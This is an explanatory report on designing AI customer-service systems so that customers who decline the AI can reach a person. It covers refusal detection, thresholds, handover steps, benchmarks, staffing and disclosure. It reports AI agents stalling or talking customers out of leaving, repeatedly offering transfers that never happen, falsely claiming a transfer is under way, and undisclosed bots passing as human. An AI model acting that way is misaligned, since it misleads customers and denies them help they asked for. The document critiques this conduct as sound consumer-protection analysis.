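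Finally, the customer may have declined in an earlier conversation. If the bank customer asked for a person by telephone on Monday and opens the chat on Tuesday, she should not have to ask again. The bank can manage this only if it stores her refusal with her account, where it is available in every channel, rather than with the conversation. A note that she prefers a person is enough, and leaving out the reason avoids keeping information about her health. She may still want the chatbot for things like opening hours, so the chat could begin by offering her a choice between the chatbot and a person.

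### How a system detects one

The oldest method is to have ordinary code check for a fixed command (a key, word or button) before any AI system processes the input. On the telephone, software decodes the keypad's tones the same way no matter who presses the key. In a chat, the code compares each message with a short list of words, such as "agent", and transfers the customer if one matches. Requiring the whole message to match prevents a transfer when a customer only mentions a "travel agent". Similarly, pressing zero should not count as a request for a person while a caller is entering an account number.

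Fixed rules rarely raise false alarms but miss many real cases. Gros and colleagues wrote a set of rules that covered over 100,000 ways of asking "are you a robot?" and tested them on 370 new messages from 31 people. The rules raised no false alarms but recognised only 47.6% of the real questions. BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained on labelled examples, recognised 93.7% with few false alarms. Current models would do better. The study tested questions about identity, not refusals, but people will also find ways of declining that no list contains.

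BERT was used here as an intent classifier, a model that sorts messages by what the person wants. To build one for refusals, staff label a few thousand real messages as refusals or not, including many near misses, and a developer trains the model on them. The classifier scores each new message between 0 and 1, and the system transfers the person if the score passes a threshold. The classifier should also receive the previous few messages, because "no, I already said" could be a refusal or a correction to a delivery address.

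In many newer agents, a language model conducts the conversation without a separate classifier. It has a set of tools, which are functions it can call, such as looking up an order or transferring the customer. At each turn it processes its instructions and the conversation so far, then produces either a reply or a tool call. If it calls the transfer tool, the software connects a member of staff. A model like this can recognise a refusal that is sarcastic, misspelled or buried in a long complaint, but whether it acts on the refusal depends on its instructions.

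The instructions that researchers use to test such agents mostly make it hard for a customer to refuse the AI. The retail policy reproduced in *TRACER* (2026) has the agent transfer a customer only if it cannot handle the request itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for an imaginary bank. If a customer wants a human for something the agent can do, the agent must explain that it can help and try to do so, and it may transfer her once she has asked four times. The rules in *PolicyGuide* (2026) allow a transfer when a customer insists on something the company forbids, so a customer who demands a forbidden refund could reach a person sooner than one who politely declines to deal with the agent.

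These are test materials, and a real bank may write better ones. From January, a large business in California could hardly use the four-request rule, because AB 1609 lets customers ask for an agent without trying the chatbot first. But developers compare and tune their agents on tests like these, and an agent tuned to score well on them will learn to talk people out of leaving.

Efforts to make agents less compliant could add to the problem. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers plausible but wrong ideas about how to solve their problem, and five leading models' scores on customer service tasks fell by 11% to 37%. An obvious remedy is to train agents to push back when a customer suggests the wrong solution. Developers who do this should make an exception when a customer asks for a person, because a customer who declines the agent has not misdiagnosed anything.

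The methods work best together. Code can check first for fixed commands and stored refusals, a classifier can then score the message, and the language model can still call the transfer tool if both miss a refusal. Detection by any one of them should be enough for a transfer. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) describe a more elaborate combination that turns a written policy into a program. Small language models answer narrow questions, ordinary code handles exact tasks such as counting, and more code combines the results into a decision. For refusals, the questions might be whether this message asks for a person and whether the customer has since changed her mind.

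Mazza and Levi tested their method on four tasks, including 371 conversations in which the program had to judge escalation from evidence spread over several turns. It had the highest average accuracy across the four tasks of the methods they compared, and its decisions varied less between repeated runs than those of large reasoning models. The method also records the answer to every question, so a company can see why it missed a particular refusal.

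### How sure the system should be

A classifier's score has to be turned into a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a person is refusing, *m* the cost of a missed refusal and *t* the cost of a needless transfer. The expected costs are

- keeping the person with the AI system: *p* × *m*
- transferring them: (1 − *p*) × *t*

Transferring is cheaper when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *t*, which rearranges to

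*p* > *t* / (*t* + *m*)

If missing a refusal is nine times as bad as transferring someone needlessly, the threshold is 1/10, so the system should transfer a person even when the odds are almost nine to one that they were not refusing. The threshold is this low because a needless transfer takes little more than some staff time and a wait, whereas a missed refusal can leave someone stuck with an unsolved problem.

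Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations contain a refusal. A detector recognises 90% of them (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500 conversations:

| | Transferred | Not transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Refused (500) | 450 | 50 |
| Did not refuse (9,500) | 190 | 9,310 |

At a cost ratio of nine to one, the 50 missed refusals cost as much as 450 needless transfers and account for most of the total cost of 640*t*. Nearly a third of the 640 transfers are needless, but that doesn't show that the detector is too sensitive. If a lower threshold raised recall to 95% and false alarms to 3%, the system would miss 25 people and needlessly transfer 285, and the total cost would fall to 510*t*. Lowering the threshold reduces the total cost as long as each extra refusal caught brings fewer than nine extra needless transfers.

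The rule works only if the score is a true probability, and often it isn't. Because refusals are rare in live traffic, developers commonly train classifiers on a sample with about as many refusals as other messages. If half the training messages were refusals but only 5% of live ones are, a score of 0.1 means a real probability of about 0.6%, and a threshold of 0.1 would send staff many needless transfers. The right threshold for that classifier is about 0.68. A developer can find it by checking what share of messages at each score are refusals in a sample of live traffic.

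A language model that decides when to transfer has a threshold too, though nobody has set it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this threshold for a related decision, whether a model should act on its own prediction or pass the case to a human. The study gave eight models cases such as loan applications, each with a hint and a statement of the hint's accuracy, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. For some models it was about 54%. Others escalated most cases even when the hint was over 90% accurate, and neither size nor model family predicted which models did this.

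Telling Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that an error was four times as bad as an escalation barely improved its choices. When it could also reason at length before answering, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 79%, and training it on worked examples of the calculation made it almost perfect. The models in this experiment were weighing the risk of their own error, not the chance that a customer was refusing them. Still, "transfer the customer when appropriate" could mean almost anything to an agent, so a developer should measure how the agent applies it or, better, leave the comparison with the threshold to ordinary code.

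When the system is unsure whether a customer is declining, it can ask, "Would you like a person?" If asking is a fifth as bad as a needless transfer and the customer's answer resolves the doubt, asking is the best choice whenever the probability that the customer is declining is between about 2% and 80%. The system should ask only once. A customer who has plainly said "agent" should not have to confirm it, and the question does not help someone whose answers the software cannot understand.

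### Why asking again does not rescue everyone

The 50 people the detector missed can ask again, but it may miss the same people each time because of how they speak or write. If every request had the same 90% chance of being recognised, the detector would miss about 5 of them a second time and probably none a third.

Suppose the system recognises 98% of requests from 450 of the people who refuse, but only 18% from the other 50, whose accent it handles badly. It still recognises 90% overall and misses 50 people, but 41 of them belong to the smaller group. After a second request, about 34 people have still not been recognised, and after a third, about 28. If the rule requires four requests, someone in the smaller group would have to ask about 22 times on average before the system counted four.

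The figures are invented, but speech recognition does make more errors with some accents than others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared the word error rate (roughly the share of words a system gets wrong) for a standard American or British accent with the rate for the worst-recognised accent. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets.

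Dialect, like accent, affects how accurately systems recognise speech. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. When speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", the systems made more errors across the whole utterance. When speakers shortened a final pair of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", the errors were mostly limited to that word. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. A caller who asks "You a real person?" leaves out "are", and a clinic that chose "front desk" as its spoken command would be relying on "desk", which many callers shorten.

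Neither study tested requests for a person, and a high word error rate does not always mean a missed request. Software can also miss a request when the rate is low. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench* that a transcript can be almost perfect by word error rate and still have one wrong character in a confirmation code, which makes the code useless. Similarly, if the software mishears only "agent" in a twelve-word sentence, the error rate is low but the software misses the refusal.

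Noise has a similar effect, and a caller who lives in a noisy home will have the same problem on every attempt. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company. The agents completed 38.7% of calls with clean audio but only 8.6% with a television in the background, and some replied to speech from the television. *τ-Voice* (2026) also found that voice agents did worse with noise, accents and realistic turn-taking, and warned that they may systematically underserve people with speech impediments.

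Errors in detecting written refusals can cluster too. BERT misclassified "r u an machine" with high confidence, and someone who writes like that will probably write the next message the same way. A second detector helps less if both work from the same faulty transcript.

For these reasons, a fixed command should work on the first attempt at any point in a conversation, whatever the classifier's score. On the telephone, the options should include a key, because a spoken command depends on the same speech recognition that may be failing the caller. The spoken command should remain for people who can't use a keypad. In a chat, a button has to work with a screen reader. The system should announce the command at the start and again whenever it fails to recognise what someone has said, because people are unlikely to guess it.

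### Recognising a refusal and still not acting on it

A model may correctly identify what a person wants and still choose the wrong action. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that pick one option from a fixed list for software to carry out. These lists often end with a fallback, such as "Other", that leads to general support or a human.

The researchers gave each model a message with fifteen ordinary options and a fallback. The message's category had its own option in one version, and in the other they removed that option so that the fallback was the right choice. They also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing the categories it covered or by saying it covered everything that didn't have its own option.

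One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate test. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when the correct choice was a fallback described by what it excluded. Another model was given the correct category and still chose the fallback, described the same way, in only 14.8% of the cases that called for it.

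Small changes in presentation also affected the results. For one model, the description by exclusion did 41 points worse than the list when the fallback came first among the options, and 35 points better when it came eleventh. For another model, renaming the fallback from "Other" to "None" cut the share of messages it handled correctly in both versions from 43.8% to 22.7%.

Xie and colleagues tried two remedies that a builder could copy. First, they adjusted the threshold for choosing the fallback. This raised Intern-Decision's success on cases that needed the fallback from 22.6% to 75.6%, but needless fallbacks rose from 1.4% to 20.6%. Second, they had the model name only the category and used ordinary code to look up the action. This raised the share of messages it got right in both versions from 21% to 65.8%, but also sent many messages to the fallback needlessly.

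All four models in the main test were small, and one did much better than the rest. None of the messages was a refusal. The design lesson still applies directly, because a company that lets requests for a person fall under "Other" is relying on the option these models used worst. "Wants a person" should be a separate option, and code should make the transfer whenever the model selects it. If the developers reword or reorder the options, they should test again.

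### What existing tests measure

For years, researchers have studied when a chatbot should hand a conversation over to a human, mostly as a problem of predicting failure. *Time to Transfer* (2020) defined the task as monitoring a conversation, predicting software failures or negative emotions in the customer, and handing over in time. Its stated aims were to satisfy customers and use staff efficiently. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) combined this prediction with an estimate of how satisfied the customer would be. A model trained this way has little evidence that a handoff is needed when a cheerful customer writes in her first message that she would rather deal with a person, because nothing has failed and she isn't upset.

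Current benchmarks test whole agents. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which several later tests build on, one language model plays a customer with a scripted problem and another plays the agent, which has tools and a policy to follow. An automatic check then determines whether the agent succeeded, often from the final state of the company's database. Each task has a correct ending, so the benchmark can count a transfer to a human as a mistake whenever the agent could have reached that ending itself.

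Later benchmarks have names for this mistake. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives its simulated customers emotions, lists "Wrong Transfer" among the agent's faults. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) calls it "Unnecessary Escalation" and gives the example of a customer who wanted a gift card instead of a PayPal refund. The agent refused, she objected that this was unfair, and the agent transferred her. She had not asked for a person, so the label is reasonable, though some companies would want the agent to transfer her.

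Meyer and colleagues report that agents transferred 7.6% of angry simulated callers and 4.1% of calm ones, in a benchmark where no task required a transfer and no script told the caller to ask for one. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the whole difference. A real caller who shouts at the software may well want a person. The simulated callers were only following scripts, so the benchmark can't show whether the agents were wrong to treat anger as a refusal.

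The largest omission is people who refuse an agent that could have served them. A customer might want a person to fix her address even if the bank's chatbot could do it. Apart from the four-request rule in *τ-Knowledge*, none of these benchmarks seems to give an agent credit for transferring her, and most of their policies would count the transfer against it. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent keeps the customers it can help, including those who have asked for a person.

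A developer could build a better test without much difficulty, using tasks that the agent already completes reliably. The simulated customer would decline at the start of some tasks and halfway through others, and in some would decline only by asking whether the agent is a robot. The agent would pass if it transferred the customer at the first clear refusal. To count needless transfers, the test would also include matching tasks in which the customer says something that only resembles a refusal, such as a complaint about a travel agent. The voice version should use recordings of real people with a range of accents and speech impediments.

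Simulated customers will not refuse in all the ways that real ones do, so the company also has to look for missed refusals in its own conversations. Transfer records contain only the refusals that the system caught. In the example above, staff would have to search the 9,360 conversations that did not lead to a transfer, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five missed refusals. They will find more by starting with conversations that ended in a hang-up, a repeated question or several speech recognition failures, and adding a smaller random sample to catch people who gave up quietly.

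## Handing the person over to a human

In the summer of 2026, hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, which held $125. PayPal's AI assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes", and the assistant repeated the offer word for word. It made the offer four times but never connected her. Consumer advocate Christopher Elliott tells the story in his August 2026 column, *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

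What Pollick wanted was easy to detect because the assistant had suggested it, but the handover failed. A handover has seven steps. The system acknowledges the refusal, stops the automated task, states the expected wait, offers a choice of how to wait, passes on the case, confirms that a person has it, and records the refusal. Ordinary code should run these steps, even if a language model words the messages. Otherwise, the model can write "I'm connecting you now" when no transfer has started.

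### Acknowledging the refusal and stopping the task

One sentence is enough to acknowledge a refusal, and it should not ask for a reason. Asking what the problem is about can help route the customer to the right team, but she should be able to skip the question.

Companies often want the chatbot to offer help once before it hands someone over to a human. Suppose 100 people ask for a human, the wait is ten minutes, and reading the offer takes 15 seconds. Twenty people accept. The chatbot solves 12 of their problems in two minutes each and fails with the other eight, who join the queue two minutes late. The 12 save 96 minutes in total, the eight lose 16, and reading the offer takes the whole group 25. The net saving is 55 minutes, but the 80 people who declined the offer were each delayed by 15 seconds and gained nothing.

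The company can avoid that delay by putting everyone in the queue first and making the offer while they wait. Nobody then loses a place, and the saving rises to the full 96 minutes. California's AB 1609 probably allows an offer that a customer can ignore, but not one she must answer before joining the queue.

The chatbot should offer its own help at most once before handing the customer over, and code should count the offers. It should not offer at all if a member of staff is free, if the customer has declined AI before, or if it has already failed with this problem. Even one offer will irritate someone who objects to dealing with a machine, so it should be kept to one line.

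How an AI system should stop a task depends on the task. The bank customer may have half completed a dispute form when she asks for a person. If the chatbot deletes the form, she loses her work, and if it submits the form, the bank may reject a claim she never finished. The chatbot should save a draft and tell her that it has submitted nothing. If a payment is already under way, the software should complete or reverse it and say which it did. An AI interviewer should stop recording and scoring the applicant.

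Many chat systems close a conversation after a few minutes of silence, so the bank should make sure this doesn't happen to a customer who has stopped typing because she is waiting for a person. If she faces a deadline, the bank should treat the day she asked for a person as the day she made contact, so that she isn't late because of its queue. Meeting a legal deadline may still require a letter, and the bank should tell her so.

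### Stating the wait and offering a choice

Suppose six people are ahead of her, four employees are working and each case takes eight minutes on average. An employee becomes free about every two minutes, so she can expect to wait about 14 minutes. Close to half of people told that figure will wait longer. Under the usual assumptions of queueing models, about one in ten will wait more than 21 minutes, so "about 14 minutes, and probably no more than 21" is a better message.

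In *What to Tell Consumers in Waits of Different Lengths*, Hui and Tse (1996) tested the effects of telling people how long they would wait or where they stood in the queue. Neither made a significant difference in short waits. The expected duration helped more in intermediate waits, and the place in the queue helped more in long ones. Both made the wait more acceptable and less unpleasant, but did not work by making it seem shorter. The experiment is old and did not involve chatbots, but it suggests giving people an estimate at the start and reporting their progress through the queue if the wait becomes long.

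The estimate also lets her choose how to wait:

- **Waiting in the queue** suits urgent problems, and people who can't count on being free later.
- **A callback** lets her get on with her day, but it is no use to someone who can't take calls at work or can't hear them. She should keep her place in the queue.
- **Another channel**, such as text chat or a written message, suits people who find speaking difficult or only want to leave information. It can be slow if the employee has questions.

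Callbacks pose a security problem because fraudsters also call people claiming to be their bank. The app can show the customer a short code, which the caller reads out before asking her anything. The caller should try more than once, and a missed call should not close the case.

Outside opening hours, the chatbot should not offer to transfer a customer to a person when none is available. It should say when staff return and let the customer book a call or leave a message without explaining the whole problem to the chatbot. The request should go into the morning queue so that the customer doesn't have to ask again.

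Some problems are too urgent to wait for office hours. If someone is emptying a customer's account on a Saturday night, a Monday appointment is a poor response, even where the law permits it. The bank could keep a few employees on call, which is expensive, or provide a button that freezes the account without any conversation. The button is cheap and stops the loss, but a customer who freezes her only card may be unable to buy food on Sunday, so the bank would still need someone on call to help her.

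### Passing on the case

If the chatbot passes no information to the employee, the customer has to start again, which gives her another reason to avoid the chatbot next time.

An AI-written summary is the quickest for an employee to read, while a long transcript keeps the customer waiting for minutes. But the chatbot that misunderstood her also writes the summary. "Customer disputes a purchase from a shop she has used" would accurately describe the $240 charge but omit that she never made this purchase. An employee who starts from that sentence may treat her as someone who regrets buying something.

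Writing a summary is also new automated work, done after she declined automated handling, whereas copying her messages is not. The system should therefore pass on her own words and any facts that ordinary code can copy, such as the amount, the date and the result of the identity check. It should ask her permission first, because she may object to the bank using what she told the chatbot. If the transcript is very long, the system can offer to write a summary, show it to her and let her correct it. The employee should see that software wrote the summary and be able to open the original with one click. The file should not include any recommendation from the AI system on how to decide the case.

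A company can compare transcripts with corrected summaries by randomly assigning which one staff receive at handover, among people who agree to either. It can then measure how often staff repeat a question, how long cases take and how many customers come back with the same problem.

The next step is to confirm that an employee has the case. A case can sit in a queue unopened, so the software should send the confirmation only when a named employee accepts the case. Until then, it should keep checking. If nobody accepts within the stated time, the software should apologise, give a new estimate and offer a callback again. It should not return the person to the chatbot.

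Last, the system records the refusal with her account. The record should show whether the refusal covers this case or all her dealings with the bank, and she should be able to change that. Other AI tools, and employees who might pass the case to one of them, have to check the record before they act. This check should block the kind of handoff suspected in another PayPal dispute, described in Crescenta Valley Weekly's *PROBLEM SOLVED*. Someone who appeared to be human offered to escalate the case, but the columnist suspected that this person then handed it back to an AI system, where it languished.

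### What the employee may use and decide

The Taobao experiment by Ni and colleagues suggests that banning staff from using any AI could make the human route slower and, on average, worse, though a ban would be the easiest rule to explain. Letting a language model draft every reply would undercut the promise of dealing with a person.

A reasonable default is to let employees use AI to search for information but have them write their own replies and make their own decisions. If a company wants to let them send AI-drafted replies, it should tell the customer and turn the drafting off if she objects. If her objection was to the use of her data, the company should also turn off AI transcription of her call. A deaf customer may want the transcription as captions, so she should be able to choose whether to keep it on.

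An employee who writes every word personally can still be useless. One of Elliott's readers tried to correct the date of a doctor's appointment, but the staff member kept repeating a single documented phrase. The reader accepted the wrong date and remarked that a chatbot would have served her about as well.

Elliott wants customers to reach a person with authority to make a decision. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January, similarly requires human reviewers to be trained and able to overturn the result. A company could let every employee who serves customers who decline the AI system settle cases up to a fixed amount. A $300 limit would cover the bank customer's dispute. It would also attract fraud, so the bank would need to check evidence and audit a sample of refunds.

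For larger cases, a colleague with the necessary authority should join the conversation, and the first employee should stay until that colleague understands the problem. Sending the customer to a second queue is cheaper for the bank, but it puts her through another handover. The bank should track how many cases the first employee settles. If that number is low, most people who decline the AI system are reaching someone who can listen but can't settle their case.

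### How handovers fail

Most failures leave traces in the conversation and in the system's logs, although a log of completed transfers will not show all of them.

| Failure | In the transcript | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated offers with no transfer | The same offer follows each "yes" | No transfer request, or one that returned an error |
| Transfer to another bot | A new greeting, then the same opening questions | A completed transfer with no employee's ID |
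| Dropped call | The conversation stops on hold or just after the transfer message | The line closes before an employee answers, and the customer soon calls again |
| Repeated identity checks | Staff ask again for a name, address and account number | A second check while the first is still valid |
| Case restarted from zero | "I already explained this" | Two case numbers for one problem, or a transcript that nobody opened |

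Several faults could have produced Pollick's conversation. The assistant may have had no tool for transferring her, the tool may have failed, or the software may have treated each "Yes" as a new message unconnected to the offer before it. PayPal's engineers could identify the fault from the logs, but a customer can't. To find such cases, a company should count how many people accept an offer of a human and how many of those reach one. It should also set an alert for any conversation that contains the same offer twice.

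According to PayPal's help page, customers can still reach a live agent through the Message Center when the AI cannot resolve a topic. The assistant had told Pollick that it couldn't process her request, so she seems to have been the kind of customer the page describes. It had also introduced itself as "still in beta testing". AI Incident Database's *How not to use generative AI* (2024) reproduces a customer's account of PayPal's assistant using the same phrase two years earlier. It had told her that a transaction had been declined but refused to give details, so she had to telephone a human to find out more.

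Pollick spent two weeks pursuing her refund. She wrote to PayPal's executive office and heard nothing. After Elliott contacted the company, it called her, apologised and returned the money.

Human staff cause some of these failures too. George Schulman, a reader of Elliott's column, complained that some agents asked for his phone number but had no way to call him back, and that others ended their shifts before they had finished, so he had to start again. He also objected to repeating details that the company had verified earlier the same day. An identity check should therefore carry over to the next employee for a limited time, though a new check is still justified before a risky action, such as changing the address on an account.

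It is hard to tell from a single transcript whether a company deliberately made it hard to refuse the chatbot. Hidden buttons, repeated offers and exaggerated wait times all discourage people from leaving it. Fees do so openly. Elliott reports that Frontier Airlines charges up to $25 per passenger, each way, for help from an airport agent, and $35 for booking through one of its agents. Brinsa writes that under New York City's draft rule on unhelpful chatbots and menus, a business would commit a deceptive and unconscionable practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that did not address their problem.

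Pricing can also affect handovers. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its clients therefore have one less reason to resist a transfer, since they no longer pay for both the AI system and the employee. But Zendesk now earns nothing from those conversations, which gives it a reason to build agents that avoid transfers. Clients should check their transfer records rather than rely on the vendor's success rate.

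### Telling people that the agent is a machine

People can hardly decline an AI system if they think they are talking to a person, and companies have a financial reason not to tell them. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When the chatbots did not disclose that they were chatbots, they sold as much as proficient workers. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7% and customers were curter.

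These were sales calls that customers had not asked for, so the result may not carry over to someone seeking help. *Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2022) found in scenario experiments that telling customers they were dealing with a chatbot could reduce trust when the service mattered a lot to them. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, however, disclosure made customers more likely to stay with the company. Perhaps people forgive a machine's failure more readily than a person's, or more readily than they forgive a company that misled them.

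Disclosing the use of AI therefore harms a company least in the conversations where a handover is most needed. The company should disclose it at the start, and the employee who takes over should give a name and say that they are a person, because by then the customer has good reason to wonder whether they are.

### What model developers tell their models to do

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model gives it instructions that customers don't see. A bank might write "never transfer customers to staff" or "never admit that you cannot do something". The model's developer has published its own rules about which instructions the model should follow.

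OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the developer (here, the bank), and the developer's above the user's. A model should therefore normally obey the bank's ban on transferring customers to a person, even when the customer asks for one. OpenAI defends giving developers this latitude partly because it trusts that companies with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. Competition does little to protect people who cannot easily go elsewhere.

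Under the same rules, a model should be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction. So it may refuse to transfer the customer, but it should tell her that it can't. It is less clear whether a bank's order to hide the limit would override this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that its model, Claude, should generally follow restrictions set by a company that deploys it if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Companies may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the company instructs, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, "so they can seek assistance elsewhere". It should never deny being an AI to someone who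 sincerely wants to know, and it should refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

Transferring a user who asks for a person is not on Anthropic's list of defaults. Under the bank's ban on transfers, Claude should tell the customer it can't connect her and should not pretend that a transfer is under way. Two exceptions might require more. Claude should not prevent users from getting help they urgently need, and it should not facilitate clearly illegal actions against them, including violations of consumer protection law. From January, the second exception could apply to a large business in California that ordered its chatbot never to transfer anyone, at least if the chatbot were the only way to ask for help.

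These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its document. Even a model that followed every rule could not reach an employee without a working transfer tool, so the bank still has to build the handover. The rules are most useful as a last protection against people being misled.

### The same request, handled twice

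A bank customer types, "I want to talk to a person. I did buy something from this shop, but I didn't make this purchase." The chatbot replies that it understands her frustration and can resolve most disputes faster than an agent. She asks again. It tells her to choose a reason for the dispute so that it can find the right specialist, and shows her the menu again. She picks "I don't recognise this shop", which is false. "Great, connecting you now!" it writes. Something called Disputes Assistant greets her and asks for her full name and account number. She asks whether it is a person, and it answers, "I'm here to help!" She stops typing to look for her card. Five minutes later the chat closes, and the bank's software records the conversation as one that needed no staff.

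In a better version, she types the same message and the chatbot replies, "Of course. You're in the queue for our card team. The wait is about 14 minutes, and probably no more than 21. I've saved your dispute form as a draft and haven't submitted it. You can wait here, or we can call you when it's your turn." She chooses the call. The chatbot then asks, "May I pass on your messages exactly as you wrote them, so you don't have to repeat yourself?" She agrees, and the app shows her the code 4172.

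Sixteen minutes later her phone rings. "This is Dana Ruiz from the card team. Your code is 4172. I've read your messages. You bought something from this shop on the third, but the $240 charge on the ninth isn't yours. Is that right?" The customer confirms it. Dana asks two questions about where the card was that day, refunds the money and cancels the card. "I've also made a note that you'd rather deal with a person," Dana says. "Next time you can come straight to us."

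## Staffing the human alternative in customer service

Dana Ruiz could call the bank customer within 16 minutes because the card team had enough people. Calling back that quickly gets harder as a chatbot takes over more of the bank's contacts. Waits for staff can lengthen even when a company cuts its workforce no faster than the work shrinks, and several ordinary business pressures push companies to cut faster.

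### Why small teams have long queues

Suppose the card team receives 200 calls an hour before the bank installs any AI. Calls last six minutes on average, so 20 hours of work arrive every hour. Twenty-three people answer, and each is on a call 87% of the time, a share known as *utilisation*. The staff could handle more calls than they receive, but callers still wait about 50 seconds on average because calls arrive in clusters and some run long.

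A. K. Erlang, a mathematician at Copenhagen's telephone company, worked out how to calculate such waits in 1917, and call centres still plan their staffing with his formula, Erlang C. Let *a* be the hours of work arriving per hour and *N* the number of staff. The probability that a caller has to wait is

*C* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*)

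The terms before the final *X* in the denominator are the relative chances of finding no staff busy, one busy, two busy and so on, and *X* is the relative chance of finding everyone busy. The mean wait, counting callers who get through at once, is

mean wait = *C* × *call length* / (*N* − *a*)

Suppose an AI system takes 80% of the calls. It takes the easy ones, so the 40 that remain each hour last nine minutes on average and amount to six hours of work. The bank keeps seven people, whose utilisation is 86%, almost the same as before. For this team *X* is 388.8 and the other terms add up to 244.6, so *C* is 388.8/633.4, or 61%. The mean wait is 0.61 × 9/(7 − 6), about five and a half minutes.

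| | Calls per hour | Minutes per call | Staff | Utilisation | Mean wait | Callers waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 6 | 23 | 87% | 50 seconds | 0.02% |
| After AI | 40 | 9 | 7 | 86% | 5.5 minutes | 12% |
| After AI | 40 | 9 | 8 | 75% | 1.6 minutes | 1.3% |
| After AI | 40 | 9 | 9 | 67% | 35 seconds | 0.1% |

The wait grows because it depends on the number of spare staff, *N* − *a*, rather than on percentage utilisation. The old team had three more people than the work required, and the new one has one more. A caller who finds all the lines busy waits an average of *call length*/(*N* − *a*), which was two minutes with the old team and is nine with the new one. Harder calls are only part of the cause. If the remaining calls still lasted six minutes and the bank kept five people to answer them, the mean wait across all callers would be 3.3 minutes, four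 times what it was, even with utilisation down to 80%.

Cutting staff in proportion to calls would work far worse. A fifth of 23 is between four and five, and even five people can't do six hours of work in an hour, so the queue would grow all day. Absences also affect small teams more. If one of the original 23 is ill, the mean wait doubles to about 1.7 minutes, but if one of the seven is ill, the other six have no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

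The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary in a particular way and that nobody hangs up. Real callers hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else but leaves those callers without help. Hard cases probably vary in length more than the formula assumes, which would make waits longer. The figures are therefore a planning estimate. The bank should calculate them for each half-hour of the day, since calls may average 40 an hour but reach a rate of 60 on a Monday morning.

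Nine people would bring the wait down to 35 seconds, shorter than it was before the AI system arrived. The bank would remove 14 jobs instead of 16, which would reduce its saving by an eighth, but cutting the other two jobs would make callers wait more than nine times as long. The nine staff would be off the phone a third of the time, which a manager who judges the team by utilisation will see as waste. The bank can fill some of that time with work that staff can drop when a call comes in, such as searching transcripts for refusals that the chatbot missed.

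The same team should serve people who decline the AI system and people who reach staff because it failed. Suppose the 40 callers are split evenly between these two groups. Eight people serving both groups give a mean wait of 1.6 minutes. If the bank splits them into two teams of four, the mean wait for each team is 4.6 minutes, because staff on one team can be idle while callers queue for the other. The single team needs a record of who has declined AI, and every member must be able to handle both kinds of call.

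### Skills, authority and targets

Staff become less skilled as well as fewer. New employees used to learn on easy calls, but if a chatbot answers every balance query, a recruit's first call may be about a disputed payment, from a customer who has already spent ten minutes arguing with the software. Experienced employees no longer get easy calls as a break between hard ones, and some will leave. That loss is expensive to reverse. In an interview in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), Gartner analyst Kathy Ross points out that a company has to recruit and train replacements while also restoring knowledge that may have gone.

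Employees can also lose authority once the bank has written its refund rules into the AI system, because the simplest policy is then to make staff follow the same rules on the same screens. A customer who declines the chatbot then waits five minutes for a person who gives her the same answer. The bank may not notice that its staff have lost discretion, because they used to make exceptions informally and nobody wrote them down.

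The containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff, adds a perverse incentive because it rises both when the AI system solves more problems and when staff become harder to reach. In the example, the AI system contains 160 of 200 contacts, or 80%. If ten of the 40 people in the queue give up, they count as contained and the rate rises to 85%. A manager who took that as proof that the AI system had improved could cut another staff job. The wait would then get longer, causing more people to give up and the rate to rise again.

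Mitchell (2026), in *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses*, says many companies nevertheless treat containment as their main measure of an AI system's success, and blames it for the "doom loops" that keep customers circling through automated menus. Consumer Reports makes a broader complaint about financial companies, saying their AI systems optimise for commercial goals such as lower service costs and rarely for the customer's welfare. A safer measure would count a contact as a success only if the customer's problem was solved and she did not return with it in the following week. A contact should count as a failure if the customer asked for a person and never reached one, however the conversation ended.

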